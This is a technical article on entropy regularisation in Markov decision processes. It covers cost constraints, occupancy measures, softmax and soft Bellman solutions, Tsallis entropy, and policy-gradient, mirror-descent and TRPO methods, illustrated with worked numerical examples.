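# Entropy regularisation in Markov decision processes: exploration, risk and constraints

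## Markov decision processes, constraints and convex penalties

Entropy regularisation is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward over time. The agent maximises its reward minus a penalty that grows as the agent concentrates its choices on fewer actions. The penalty is usually the negative Shannon entropy of those choices, which is highest when the agent always takes the same action in a given situation and lowest when it chooses all actions with equal probability. A weight called the temperature sets how much the penalty counts against the reward.

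Researchers describe the effect of the entropy penalty in four ways. First, it may make the problem easier to solve. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, credit it with a "tamer loss landscape". Second, it may make the agent explore, which they give as the usual reason for adding it. Third, it may protect against error and risk. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, trace its use for risk-sensitive policies back to 1972, and Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, list robustness to disturbed rewards or dynamics among the justifications in the literature. Fourth, it may help to enforce safety limits by acting as a barrier, which in constrained optimisation keeps a solution away from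 the edge of the permitted set. These are separate claims, so a proof that the penalty speeds up an algorithm does not show that the resulting policy takes fewer risks.

### The decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of choice over time. At each step the process is in some state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the process moves to the next state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to a single action in each state.

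The agent's aim is a high return, the expected sum of rewards with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

R(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

With γ = 0.9 the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. They add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of the rewards at each step. Some writers leave out the factor 1 − γ, which turns a return of 0.4 into 4 when γ = 0.9.

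The value V(s) is the return from starting in state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better or worse it is to take a now than to follow the policy.

The smallest useful example has one state and two actions. At each step, an operator runs a machine either fast or slow. Running fast gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, which represents wear. Running slow gives a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. If p is the probability of running fast, the return is p for any discount. At γ = 0.9 and p = 0.4, running fast for one step and then returning to the policy gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, an advantage of 0.06 over the policy's value of 0.4. Running slow for one step gives 0.36, an advantage of −0.04. If only reward matters, the operator should raise p to 1.

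### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

In larger problems the return is an awkward function of the policy. If a reward follows only after two right choices in a row, made with probabilities p and q, its expected size depends on the product pq. A change of variable removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure ν(s, a) records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state-action pair:

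ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) · [ Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

The entries of ν add up to 1. In the two-action example they are p for "fast" and 1 − p for "slow". The return is the sum of r(s, a) ν(s, a) over all state-action pairs, so it is linear in ν.

Not every list of numbers is a possible occupancy measure, because the agent can only be in places it has reached. The entries must be non-negative and must satisfy one balance equation per state:

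Σₐ ν(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σₛₐ P(s′|s, a) ν(s, a)

Here μ is the distribution of starting states. The left side is the total occupancy of s′, and the right side adds the starts in s′ to the later arrivals there. All these conditions are also linear, so maximising return is a linear programme, with a linear objective over a region with flat sides. Dividing ν(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s gives the policy π(a|s).

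Policies that depend on the whole history have no advantage here over policies that depend only on the current state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a short proof. Dividing any policy's occupancy measure as above gives a policy that depends only on the current state. The state visitation measures of both policies solve the same linear equation, which has a single solution, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same return.

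### Cost limits, and why they can call for randomness

A constrained MDP (CMDP) has one or more costs c(s, a) and requires the expected discounted cost of each to stay at or below a limit d. Each cost adds one linear constraint on the occupancy ν, Σₛₐ c(s, a) ν(s, a) ≤ d (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025, *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*). With the factor 1 − γ included, d limits the average cost per step.

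Suppose the limit in the two-action example is 0.4. The linear programme has two unknowns, x for "fast" and y for "slow", and maximises x subject to x + y = 1, x ≤ 0.4 and both unknowns being non-negative. The limit lowers both the optimal p and the return from 1 to 0.4. Always running fast would break the limit and always running slow would earn nothing, so the best policy randomises between them, even though the problem has no entropy term.

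A linear programme always has an optimal solution at a corner of its region, and the corners of the set of occupancy measures correspond to deterministic policies. A cost limit cuts through that set and creates new corners partway along the old edges, where the agent randomises. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, shows that for long-run average reward with K cost limits, the agent never needs to randomise in more than K states. For a single limit, he also finds an optimal policy of a round-robin type that does not randomise but can choose different actions in the same state at different times. Running the machine fast on two steps out of every five, for example, has the same long-run average cost as p = 0.4.

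A two-state example from Szepesvári shows how much reward can be lost by refusing to randomise. In the left state, the agent can stay, which gives no reward, or move right, which gives 1 in the main reward and −1 in a second reward whose expected total must not fall below zero. The right state gives 1 in both. Suppose only the first step counts and the process starts on the left with probability 0.75. The best policy stays with probability two thirds and has an expected main reward of 0.5. The only deterministic policy that meets the constraint always stays, and its expected main reward is 0.25. If the probability of starting on the left is 0.6 instead, the best probability of staying drops to one third. The best policy therefore depends on the starting distribution, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that does not.

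With the same states and actions, no reward can replace the limit. Any reward for the machine gives a return of p · r(fast) + (1 − p) · r(slow), which is linear in p. The return is therefore either highest at p = 0 or p = 1, or the same for every p, so no choice of r(fast) and r(slow) makes 0.4 the unique optimum. Subtracting a penalty of exactly 1 per unit of cost, the value given by the method of Lagrange multipliers, makes the return the same for every p. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places constrained MDPs in a wider class of problems that a fixed reward on state-action pairs cannot express.

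Szepesvári mentions objections to randomised policies on grounds of accountability and reproducibility. For example, a customer may want to know why a website showed one thing and not another. But requiring a deterministic policy lowers the return and makes the problem much harder. Checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, whereas standard algorithms solve the linear programme in polynomial time.

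### Entropy, KL divergence and temperature

The Shannon entropy of a distribution, H = −Σ p(a) log p(a), measures how spread out it is. With natural logarithms, two equally likely actions have entropy 0.693, a 90–10 split has 0.325, and an action chosen with certainty has 0.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares one distribution with another. It is the expected log-ratio Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)], and it is zero only when the two agree. From a 90–10 policy to a 50–50 reference it is 0.368. In the other direction it is 0.511, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In entropy regularisation π₀ is a reference policy, and the agent maximises

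R(π) − τ · (KL divergence from π to π₀, averaged over the states visited)

where τ is the temperature. If the reference is uniform over n actions, the KL divergence equals log n minus the entropy, so penalising one amounts to rewarding the other. A non-uniform reference pulls the agent towards some particular way of behaving, which need not be random at all.

For the machine with a uniform reference, no cost limit and τ = 1, a policy with p = 0.9 scores 0.9 − 0.368 = 0.532, while the certain choice p = 1 scores 1 − 0.693 = 0.307. At τ = 0.1, the certain choice scores higher, with 0.931 against 0.863 for p = 0.9.

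Notation for the temperature varies between papers. Müller and Cayci write τ, as does *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020), while many papers on deep reinforcement learning write α. Neu and colleagues write 1/η and Brekelmans and colleagues write 1/β, so in their formulas a large η or β means a weak penalty. Thus τ = α = 1/η = 1/β, and a temperature of 0.1 corresponds to an η or β of 10. Some papers also use these letters for other things. Milosevic and colleagues use τ for a sequence of states and actions and β for the weight on a barrier, and Brekelmans and colleagues use α to index a family of divergences.

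The penalty above uses the policy entropy, the randomness of actions given the state, but other entropies can also be penalised. Neu and colleagues compare the policy entropy with the joint entropy of state-action pairs, which is the policy entropy plus the state entropy, the spread of the states the agent visits. Either the policy entropy or the state entropy can be zero while the other is positive, so a claim that entropy makes an agent explore should specify which entropy. An agent that starts at a random point on a ring of four rooms and always moves clockwise has a policy entropy of 0 and a state entropy of log 4, or 1.386. The machine's operator, who has only one state and chooses actions by tossing a fair coin, has a policy entropy of 0.693 and a state entropy of 0.

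### Convexity, strong convexity and barriers

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. For x² between 0 and 2, the line is at height 2 in the middle and the curve is at 1. Sagnol's *Convex Optimization* defines a function as strongly convex if it stays convex after some fixed quadratic is subtracted. A straight line is convex but not strongly convex. The negative entropy of a choice between two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p is strongly convex, because its second derivative in p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is never below 4, so the function stays convex after 2p² is subtracted.

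A strongly convex penalty makes the best policy unique and stable. Without it, when two actions have almost equal payoffs, a tiny change in those payoffs can flip the best probability p of choosing one of them from 0 to 1. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that, under such a penalty, the maximiser changes at most in proportion to the change in payoffs. For two actions with a uniform reference at τ = 1, moving the payoff gap from −0.01 to +0.01 shifts p by no more than 0.005. The penalty also replaces the ordinary maximum over actions in the value equations with a smoothed one. Other penalties besides entropy work this way, and *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) builds a general theory for this larger class.

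Müller and Cayci point out, however, that when there are several states, the penalty averaged over visits is convex in the occupancy measure but generally not in the policy, because changing the policy alters both the actions and the weights on the states. They guarantee a single optimum by using the linear programme with the penalty added to its objective.

A barrier is a penalty that keeps a solution off the boundary of the permitted set. The standard barrier for a cost limit d is −log(d − cost). With d = 0.4, it is 2.3 at a cost of 0.3, 4.6 at 0.39 and 6.9 at 0.399, and it grows without bound as the cost approaches 0.4. The method needs at least one point strictly inside the limits, as *Convex Optimization* assumes. For the machine, this could be "always slow". As the weight on the barrier shrinks to zero, the penalised solutions trace a curve called the central path.

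Negative entropy, by contrast, is finite everywhere and equals 0 at p = 1, but its slope, log[p/(1 − p)], is unbounded. The slope is 4.6 at p = 0.99 and 6.9 at p = 0.999. This unbounded slope keeps the penalised optimum away from p = 0 and p = 1. At the machine's cost limit, p = 0.4, the slope is only −0.41, and the formula does not include cost.

### Two senses of safety

Milosevic and colleagues distinguish safe exploration, which requires meeting the constraints throughout learning, from safe convergence, which requires only that the final policy meet them. The two are often conflated. A robot that learns among people needs safe exploration, but safe convergence may be enough for training in a simulator, where mistakes harm nobody.

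An operator who knows nothing about the machine might begin at p = 0.5, the policy of greatest entropy, but its expected cost of 0.5 is over the limit. If p then falls through 0.45 to 0.4, learning converges to a safe policy, but the exploration was unsafe because the earlier policies exceeded the limit. A learner that starts at "always slow" and raises p through 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4 reaches the same policy and stays within the limit throughout.

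Both definitions use the CMDP's notion of a constraint, which limits expected cost but not the cost of any single run. At p = 0.4 the machine's expected cost is exactly at the limit, yet the operator chooses "fast" five or more times in about 37% of ten-step runs.

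## How an entropy penalty changes the optimal policy

Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the action with the highest value. With an entropy penalty, every action keeps some probability, and better actions get exponentially more of it. All four views of the penalty build on this result, which is easiest to derive for a single state and has the same form for many states.

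### One state: the softmax policy

Suppose the agent is in a state where action a has value Q(a). It chooses the probabilities π(a), which must add up to 1, to maximise

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − τ Σₐ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

Increasing π(a) slightly changes this objective at the rate Q(a) − τ log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − τ. At the optimum the rate must be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving a little probability from an action with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. Setting the rates equal and solving for π(a) gives the softmax policy:

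π(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ_b π₀(b) exp(Q(b)/τ)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under this policy log[π(a)/π₀(a)] equals Q(a)/τ − log Z. Substituting that into the objective cancels the action values and leaves τ log Z, which is the soft value:

τ log Σₐ π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/τ)

The softmax policy is the only optimum, because any other policy falls short of the soft value by exactly τ times its KL divergence from the softmax policy.

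For plain entropy, π₀(a) becomes 1 in both formulas. For the machine without its cost limit, at τ = 0.5, the weight on "fast" is exp(1/0.5) = 7.389 and the weight on "slow" is exp(0) = 1, so the probability of choosing "fast" is p = 7.389/8.389 = 0.881. The soft value is 0.5 × log 8.389 = 1.063, made up of about 0.88 in reward and 0.18 in entropy bonus. An operator who chooses by tossing a fair coin gets a soft value of 0.847. The shortfall of about 0.22 is τ times the KL divergence of the coin-toss policy from the softmax policy, which is 0.434.

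| Temperature τ | Probability of "fast" | Soft value, plain entropy | Soft value, uniform reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 1.063 | 0.717 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.313 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 1.948 | 0.562 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 7.444 | 0.512 |

With plain entropy, the soft value is at least the highest action value and exceeds it by at most τ log n, where n is the number of actions. With a uniform reference, the soft value lies between the average action value and the highest. Geist and colleagues identify this second version with the mellowmax operator. Both versions give the same policy because the factor 1/n appears in every term and cancels.

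Only differences between action values affect the policy. Adding 5 to both rewards would raise the soft value by 5 and leave p at 0.881. Multiplying the rewards and the temperature by 10 would also leave p unchanged, so a temperature of 0.5 may be high or low depending on the scale of the rewards.

A non-uniform reference policy changes the optimal odds of "fast" against "slow". At τ = 0.5, the reward gap of 1 multiplies the reference odds by 7.389. If the reference policy runs the machine fast one time in ten, the odds rise from 1/9 to 0.82 and p is 0.45. If the reference policy never runs it fast, p stays at zero however large the reward gap is. Neu and colleagues therefore work with reference policies that give every action a positive probability.

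### Many states: the soft Bellman equation

When actions have later consequences, the value of an action has to include everything the agent can earn afterwards, net of later penalties. The equations are simplest without the factor 1 − γ, so that values are discounted sums and not averages. (If the factor stays in the values, (1 − γ)τ takes the place of τ.) The soft Bellman equation is then

V(s) = τ log Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ), with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

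In the ordinary Bellman equation, Q is defined the same way, but V(s) is the maximum of Q(s, a) over actions. With the entropy penalty, the optimal policy in each state is the softmax policy, π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/τ).

For the machine at γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.5 with plain entropy, V = 1.063/0.1 = 10.63. Running fast has value 1 + 0.9 × 10.63 = 10.57, and running slow has value 9.57. The gap is still 1, so p is still 0.881.

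V appears on both sides of the equation, so it is not obvious that a solution exists or that there is only one. Geist and colleagues prove both using two properties of the right-hand side, treated as an operation that turns one guess for V into another. A higher guess never gives a lower result, and adding a constant c to the guess in every state adds γc to the result. If two guesses differ by at most ε in any state, the first is no higher than the second plus ε, so its result is no higher than the second's result plus γε. The same holds with the guesses swapped. The operation therefore shrinks the largest difference between two guesses to at most γ times its size. There cannot be two different solutions, because the operation would leave the difference between them unchanged. Repeating the operation from any starting guess converges to the solution. For the machine, a first guess of 0 leads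 to 1.06, then 2.02, then 2.88, and the distance to 10.63 falls by a tenth each time.

Geist and colleagues prove the result for any strongly convex penalty Ω on the action probabilities in each state, not just the entropy penalty. They replace the log-sum-exp with the convex conjugate of Ω, which is the maximum of Σ π(a) Q(a) − Ω(π) over π for given action values Q. The derivative of the conjugate with respect to Q(a) is the optimal probability of action a. They also show that a single policy is optimal from every starting state, whereas the optimal policy in a constrained MDP can depend on the starting state.

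The result also extends to continuous actions, such as a steering angle. *Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized MDPs with Neural Network Approximation* (2022) replaces the sum over actions with an integral against a fixed measure on the action space, and the solution is again unique. Long-run average reward has no discount to shrink the differences, but Neu and colleagues show that the solution V is still unique up to a constant added to the value of every state, which does not affect the policy.

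### The same equation from the linear programme

Neu and colleagues derive the soft Bellman equation differently, by adding the penalty to the objective of the linear programme over occupancy measures. They work with average reward and note that the result carries over to discounted reward.

In the discounted version, each state's balance equation gets a Lagrange multiplier V(s), which acts as a price on occupying that state. The penalty is τ Σ ν(s, a) log[π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)], where π is the policy obtained from ν. Its slope with respect to ν(s, a) is simply τ log[π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)], because the terms that arise from the change in π cancel. At the optimum, this slope must equal the net gain from a little more occupancy of the pair:

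r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) − V(s) = τ log[π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)]

Solving for π gives the softmax policy, and requiring its probabilities to add up to 1 in each state gives the soft Bellman equation. The multipliers are therefore the soft values. The soft Bellman equation belongs to the dual of the penalised programme, the companion problem whose unknowns are these multipliers. For the machine, the left side for "fast" is 10.57 − 10.63, which is −0.063 when calculated from unrounded values, and the right side is 0.5 × log 0.881, also −0.063.

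This derivation finds the true optimum only if the penalty is convex in ν. To prove convexity, Neu and colleagues take two occupancy measures and compute how far the penalty at the first lies above its tangent at the second. This gap, known as a Bregman divergence, is τ times the KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over the states that the first policy visits. It is never negative, so the penalty never falls below its tangents and is therefore convex. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) extends the result to every convex penalty on the policy.

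A small example shows why convexity holds in the occupancy measure but can fail in the policy. An agent starts in a lobby and enters a room with probability x. If it enters, it stays there and presses one of two buttons at every step, choosing the first with probability y. If it does not enter, it has no more choices. At γ = 0.9 the later steps have a total discounted weight of 9, so with a uniform reference and τ = 1 the penalty is k(x) + 9x · k(y), where k(p) is the KL divergence of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p from a uniform choice.

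One policy has x = 0.1 and y = 1, with a penalty of 0.99. Another has x = 0.9 and y = 0.8, with a penalty of 1.93. Averaging the two policies gives x = 0.5 and y = 0.9, with a penalty of 1.66. This is higher than 1.46, the average of the two penalties, so the penalty is not convex in the policy.

Averaging the occupancy measures also gives x = 0.5, but y becomes 0.82. The second policy is in the room nine times as often as the first, so its behaviour there gets nine times the weight. The penalty is now 1.00, below the average of the two policies' penalties, as convexity requires.

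### Policy entropy and joint entropy

The soft Bellman equation depends on penalising the policy entropy, also called the conditional entropy. Neu and colleagues also solve the problem for the joint entropy of state-action pairs. The optimal occupancy of each pair is then proportional to a reference occupancy times the exponential of the pair's advantage divided by τ. One constant normalises all the pairs, whereas the softmax policy has one for each state, so the dual problem is to minimise a single log-sum-exp over all states and actions and does not split into one equation per state.

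The two penalties can lead to different behaviour even when all rewards are zero. Suppose a lobby has three doors, two leading to room X and one to room Y. The agent stays in whichever room it enters and has only one action there. An agent that maximises policy entropy chooses each door with equal probability, so it enters X with probability 67%. An agent that maximises joint entropy also benefits from dividing its time evenly between the rooms, so at γ = 0.9 it enters X with probability 52%.

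### Where strong convexity holds

The gap between a strongly convex function and its tangent grows at least in proportion to the squared distance from the point of contact. For action probabilities the convenient distance is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences. Within one state, the gap between negative entropy and its tangent is a KL divergence, and Pinsker's inequality bounds it from below:

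KL(p, q) ≥ ½ (Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|)²

The l1 distance between a 90–10 split and a 50–50 split is 0.8, so the bound is 0.32, which is below the actual divergence in either direction. The inequality makes negative entropy strongly convex with constant 1 in every state, and the penalty strongly convex with constant τ. The joint entropy treats all state-action pairs as a single distribution, so by the same inequality its negative is strongly convex in the occupancy measure.

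Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the negative policy entropy is strongly convex over occupancy measures in the l1 norm if every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. The strong convexity constant shrinks in proportion to that frequency. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proves strong convexity, by writing the gap between a chord and the function as a sum of log-ratios between policies, weighted by visits.

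The visiting condition is sufficient, but with discounting, strong convexity holds without it. Let δ be the average l1 difference between two policies over the states that the first one visits. By Pinsker's inequality, the gap above the tangent is at least ½τδ². Different actions also lead to different later states, but discounting limits the total l1 change in occupancy to δ/(1 − γ). The gap is therefore at least ½τ(1 − γ)² times the squared l1 distance between the occupancy measures, however rarely the agent visits some states. The strong convexity constant τ(1 − γ)² is only 0.01τ at γ = 0.9, so the guaranteed curvature is weak when γ is close to 1.

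This bound applies only to occupancy measures that policies can produce in the same MDP from the same start. The penalty is linear between two arbitrary lists of numbers that imply the same policy but different state totals. The restriction to one MDP and one start may explain a disagreement between two papers. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, Jeon and colleagues (2020) held that a strictly convex penalty on the policy is not always strictly convex in the occupancy measure, whereas Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that it is. The penalty is strictly convex within one MDP because two different occupancy measures must come from policies that differ in some state both policies visit.

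A policy is harder to recover from its occupancy measure in states the agent rarely visits. If the agent spends 1% of its time in a state, switching from a 50–50 choice to a certain one there changes that state's occupancy entries by a total of only 0.01. If the agent never reaches the state, the occupancy measure doesn't show what it would do there, although the soft Bellman equation still gives action probabilities. A common safeguard is to assume that every state has a positive starting probability, as *Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (2026) does. At γ = 0.9, a state with a starting probability of 0.25 has an occupancy of at least 0.025 under every policy.

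### What strong convexity provides

Strong convexity within each state makes the optimal policy unique and also limits how much it can change when the action values change. If no action value changes by more than ε, the action probabilities change by at most ε/τ in total. Suppose the reward for running the machine fast rises from 1 to 1.1. At τ = 0.5 the bound allows a total change of 0.2, and the actual change is about 0.04, with p rising from 0.881 to 0.900. The bound is loose at low temperatures. At τ = 0.01, it allows a complete switch from one action to another if the values change by 0.02. Errors in the rewards can also build up over time. An error of ε at every step can change the action values by ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε at γ = 0.9.

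An entropy penalty also lets an observer learn more about rewards from behaviour. Someone who knows that τ = 0.5 and sees the machine running fast 88.1% of the time can calculate the reward gap as 0.5 × log(0.881/0.119), or about 1. Without the penalty, an operator who always runs it fast reveals only that "fast" is at least as good as "slow".

In problems with many states, the observer still can't identify the reward exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that an entropy penalty lets the observer recover it up to potential shaping, which adds a number φ(s) to the reward in each state s and subtracts γ times the expected φ of the next state. These terms cancel along any path except at the start, so they change every policy's return by the same amount.

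### Tsallis entropy and actions with zero probability

Under a strongly convex penalty, the optimal policy can still give some actions zero probability. Shannon entropy prevents this because its slope is unbounded, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call penalties with this property steep. The negative Tsallis entropy, ½(Σ π(a)² − 1), is strongly convex but not steep, since its slope with respect to π(a) is π(a), which is bounded.

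The resulting policy, known as sparsemax, is

π(a) = max(0, [Q(a) − κ]/τ)

where κ is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any action whose value is below κ gets a probability of exactly zero. Suppose three actions have values of 1, 0.8 and 0 at τ = 0.5. The threshold is 0.65 and the probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. With Shannon entropy they would be 0.55, 0.37 and 0.07.

With two actions, the optimal policy under the Tsallis penalty never takes the worse action if the actions' values differ by at least τ. For the machine, the values differ by 1, so the operator always runs it fast at τ = 0.5 and runs it fast with probability 0.75 at τ = 2.

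The general results of Geist and colleagues also cover this penalty, so the optimal policy is unique and the regularised Bellman equation has one solution. However, the agent is no longer guaranteed to keep trying every action. The observer may also no longer be able to recover the reward up to potential shaping, because a zero probability shows only that an action's value is below the threshold.

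Giving bad actions zero probability helps when there are many of them. Suppose one action is worth 1 and a thousand others are worth 0. At τ = 0.5 with Shannon entropy, the good action has a weight of 7.389 and the others have a combined weight of 1,000, so the agent chooses the good action only 0.7% of the time. With Tsallis entropy at the same temperature, the agent always chooses it.

### How the number of actions distorts the optimum

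Shannon entropy rewards the agent for having more actions available, whether or not the choice between them matters. If n actions in a state all have value q, the soft value of the state is q + τ log n. With ten equal actions and temperature τ = 0.5, the bonus is 0.5 × log 10 = 1.15, and the agent receives it each time it visits the state. The Tsallis bonus for ten equal actions at the same temperature is only 0.225, and it stays below 0.25 for any number of actions.

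An entropy bonus can outweigh real rewards. Suppose an agent chooses once between two rooms and then stays in the one it chose. Room A has a single button that gives a reward of 1 at every step. Room B has ten buttons that give no reward, but choosing among them uniformly at random earns an entropy bonus of 1.15 per step. At γ = 0.9 the soft value of room A is 10 and that of room B is 11.5, so the agent chooses room B 94% of the time.

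If every state has the same number of actions and the process never ends, the uniform reference changes every policy's score by the same amount, so it does not change the optimal policy. If the task can end, the number of actions matters even when it is the same in every state, because the agent stops receiving the bonus when it finishes. With ten nearly equal actions and τ = 0.5, the agent gains about 1.15 from each extra step, which may be enough to make it delay finishing.

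Penalising KL divergence from a reference policy that is uniform within each state removes this bonus. The divergence is never negative, so the agent's penalised return cannot exceed the rewards it collects. In the example, room B's soft value falls to 0, room A's stays at 10, and the agent chooses room A almost every time.

Duplicated actions need a different correction, because they change the optimal policy without changing what the machine can do. Suppose the machine gets a second "slow" button that does exactly what the first one does. With plain entropy at τ = 0.5, the optimal probability of running fast falls from 0.881 to 7.389/9.389, or 0.787. With ten "slow" buttons, it falls to 0.425.

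A uniform reference over the buttons does not help, because it gives every button the same factor, which cancels in the softmax formula. The reference has to split its probability equally between the two outcomes, giving one half to "fast" and one quarter to each of the two "slow" buttons. This brings p back to 0.881, but the designer must know which actions are duplicates. With continuous actions, the designer must similarly choose a measure on the action space, since a measure that is uniform in a car's speed, for example, is not uniform in its kinetic energy.

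Even when the reference policy removes the bonus for having more actions, the agent still favours states where precision is unnecessary. For example, consider two rooms with ten buttons each. In the first, one button gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. In the second, every button gives 0.3. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.5, the soft value per step is 0.25 in the first room and 0.3 in the second. The agent therefore prefers the second room, although it could collect more than three times as much reward by always pressing the right button in the first. A reference that gives the good button a probability of 0.9 would raise the first room's soft value to 0.95, but the designer would already have to know which button was good.

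## The penalty as an aid to optimisation

The softmax policy solves the penalised problem, but an algorithm still has to find it. On the first view of entropy, the penalty helps by reshaping the objective so that simple ascent methods reach a good policy sooner, or reach one where they would otherwise fail. This explanation does not involve exploration, so if it is right, the penalty should help even an algorithm that knows all the rewards and transition probabilities exactly.

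### Flat regions and bad starting points

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the return fastest. In the simplest version, each state-action pair has its own parameter θ(s, a), called a logit, and π(a|s) is proportional to exp θ(s, a). With a single state and rewards r(a), the slope of the return with respect to θ(a) is

π(a) · [r(a) − average reward under π]

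If the policy rarely takes an action, the factor π(a) makes the slope for that action close to zero, however good the action is. For the machine, the slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.01 and at p = 0.99. The learner is therefore slow to leave a bad policy and to finish approaching a good one.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with three actions that have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, exact gradient updates bring the policy close to the best one within 100 steps. From 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the policy first shifts towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

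Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, found a similar difficulty on a 5 × 5 grid with a larger reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. They computed the gradient exactly, which ruled out sampling noise, yet about 25% of random starts ended in a suboptimal policy. When they added an entropy bonus and reduced it during training, none of the starts did.

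To find out why, they moved the parameters a short way in random directions and recorded how the objective changed. Around the policy that heads for the smaller reward, the slope was negligible and no sampled direction improved the return. With the entropy bonus, many directions improved the objective. They also evaluated policies along a straight line between the two solutions. Under the plain return, a valley of poor policies lay between them, but with more random policies and the entropy bonus, a smooth path connected them.

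Ahmed and colleagues then tested three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. They controlled randomness directly through the standard deviation σ of a Gaussian policy and removed it when measuring performance. In Hopper and Walker, policies with σ above 0.1 soon earned more reward than policies with σ = 0.1. More randomness also sped up learning in HalfCheetah, but across the tasks only some final policies were better, and the smoothing effect depended on the environment. These results suggest that random policies can aid optimisation in some tasks, but they are only indirect evidence about the entropy penalty. Ahmed and colleagues also warn that when there are many parameters, random directions can miss those an optimiser would follow.

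### Mirror descent and dual averaging

Neu and colleagues use convex optimisation to sort entropy-regularised algorithms into two families by their reference policy. Mirror descent penalises distance from the previous policy, while dual averaging penalises distance from a fixed policy, often the uniform one, and usually weakens the penalty as learning proceeds.

The mirror descent update follows from the softmax formula. Let π_old be the last policy and let 1/η be the weight on the penalty, so that η acts as a step size. In each state the learner maximises

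Σₐ π(a) A(a) − (1/η) Σₐ π(a) log[π(a)/π_old(a)]

This is the one-state problem of the previous section with A in place of Q, π_old in place of π₀ and 1/η in place of τ. Its solution is

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) exp(η A(s, a))

Without the factor 1 − γ, the advantages of the machine's two actions differ by 1, so each update multiplies the odds of "fast" by exp(η). With η = 1 and a start at p = 0.5, p rises to 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953 over the first three updates and continues towards 1. Because the reference policy moves with the learner, the penalty limits the size of each step but does not stop the policy from approaching the unpenalised optimum.

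In dual averaging, the reference π₀ stays fixed and the policy at step k is proportional to π₀ exp(η_k A). With a single state, if η_k is constant, the policy stays at the softmax policy with temperature 1/η. If η_k = k, it goes through the same values as in mirror descent. The two methods differ when there are several states, because the advantages then change with the policy. Mirror descent adds up the advantages from every earlier step in its logits, while dual averaging uses only the latest ones.

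### TRPO and A3C

A full step of either method requires solving a soft Bellman equation, which takes a lot of computation. Practical algorithms approximate this step, and Neu and colleagues used their framework to check two of them.

Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, limits the KL divergence between successive policies. In its exact form, with the limit written as a penalty, it computes the ordinary advantages of the current policy and applies the mirror descent update above, ignoring how the new policy will change the states the agent visits. Neu and colleagues show that this version is identical to MDP-E, an algorithm that Even-Dar and colleagues had analysed in 2009 for problems in which the rewards can change over time. That analysis implies that exact TRPO converges to the optimal policy. Schulman and colleagues had claimed only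 that the policies never get worse, which would allow them to stall at a suboptimal one. The convergence result does not automatically apply to TRPO with a neural network and estimated advantages.

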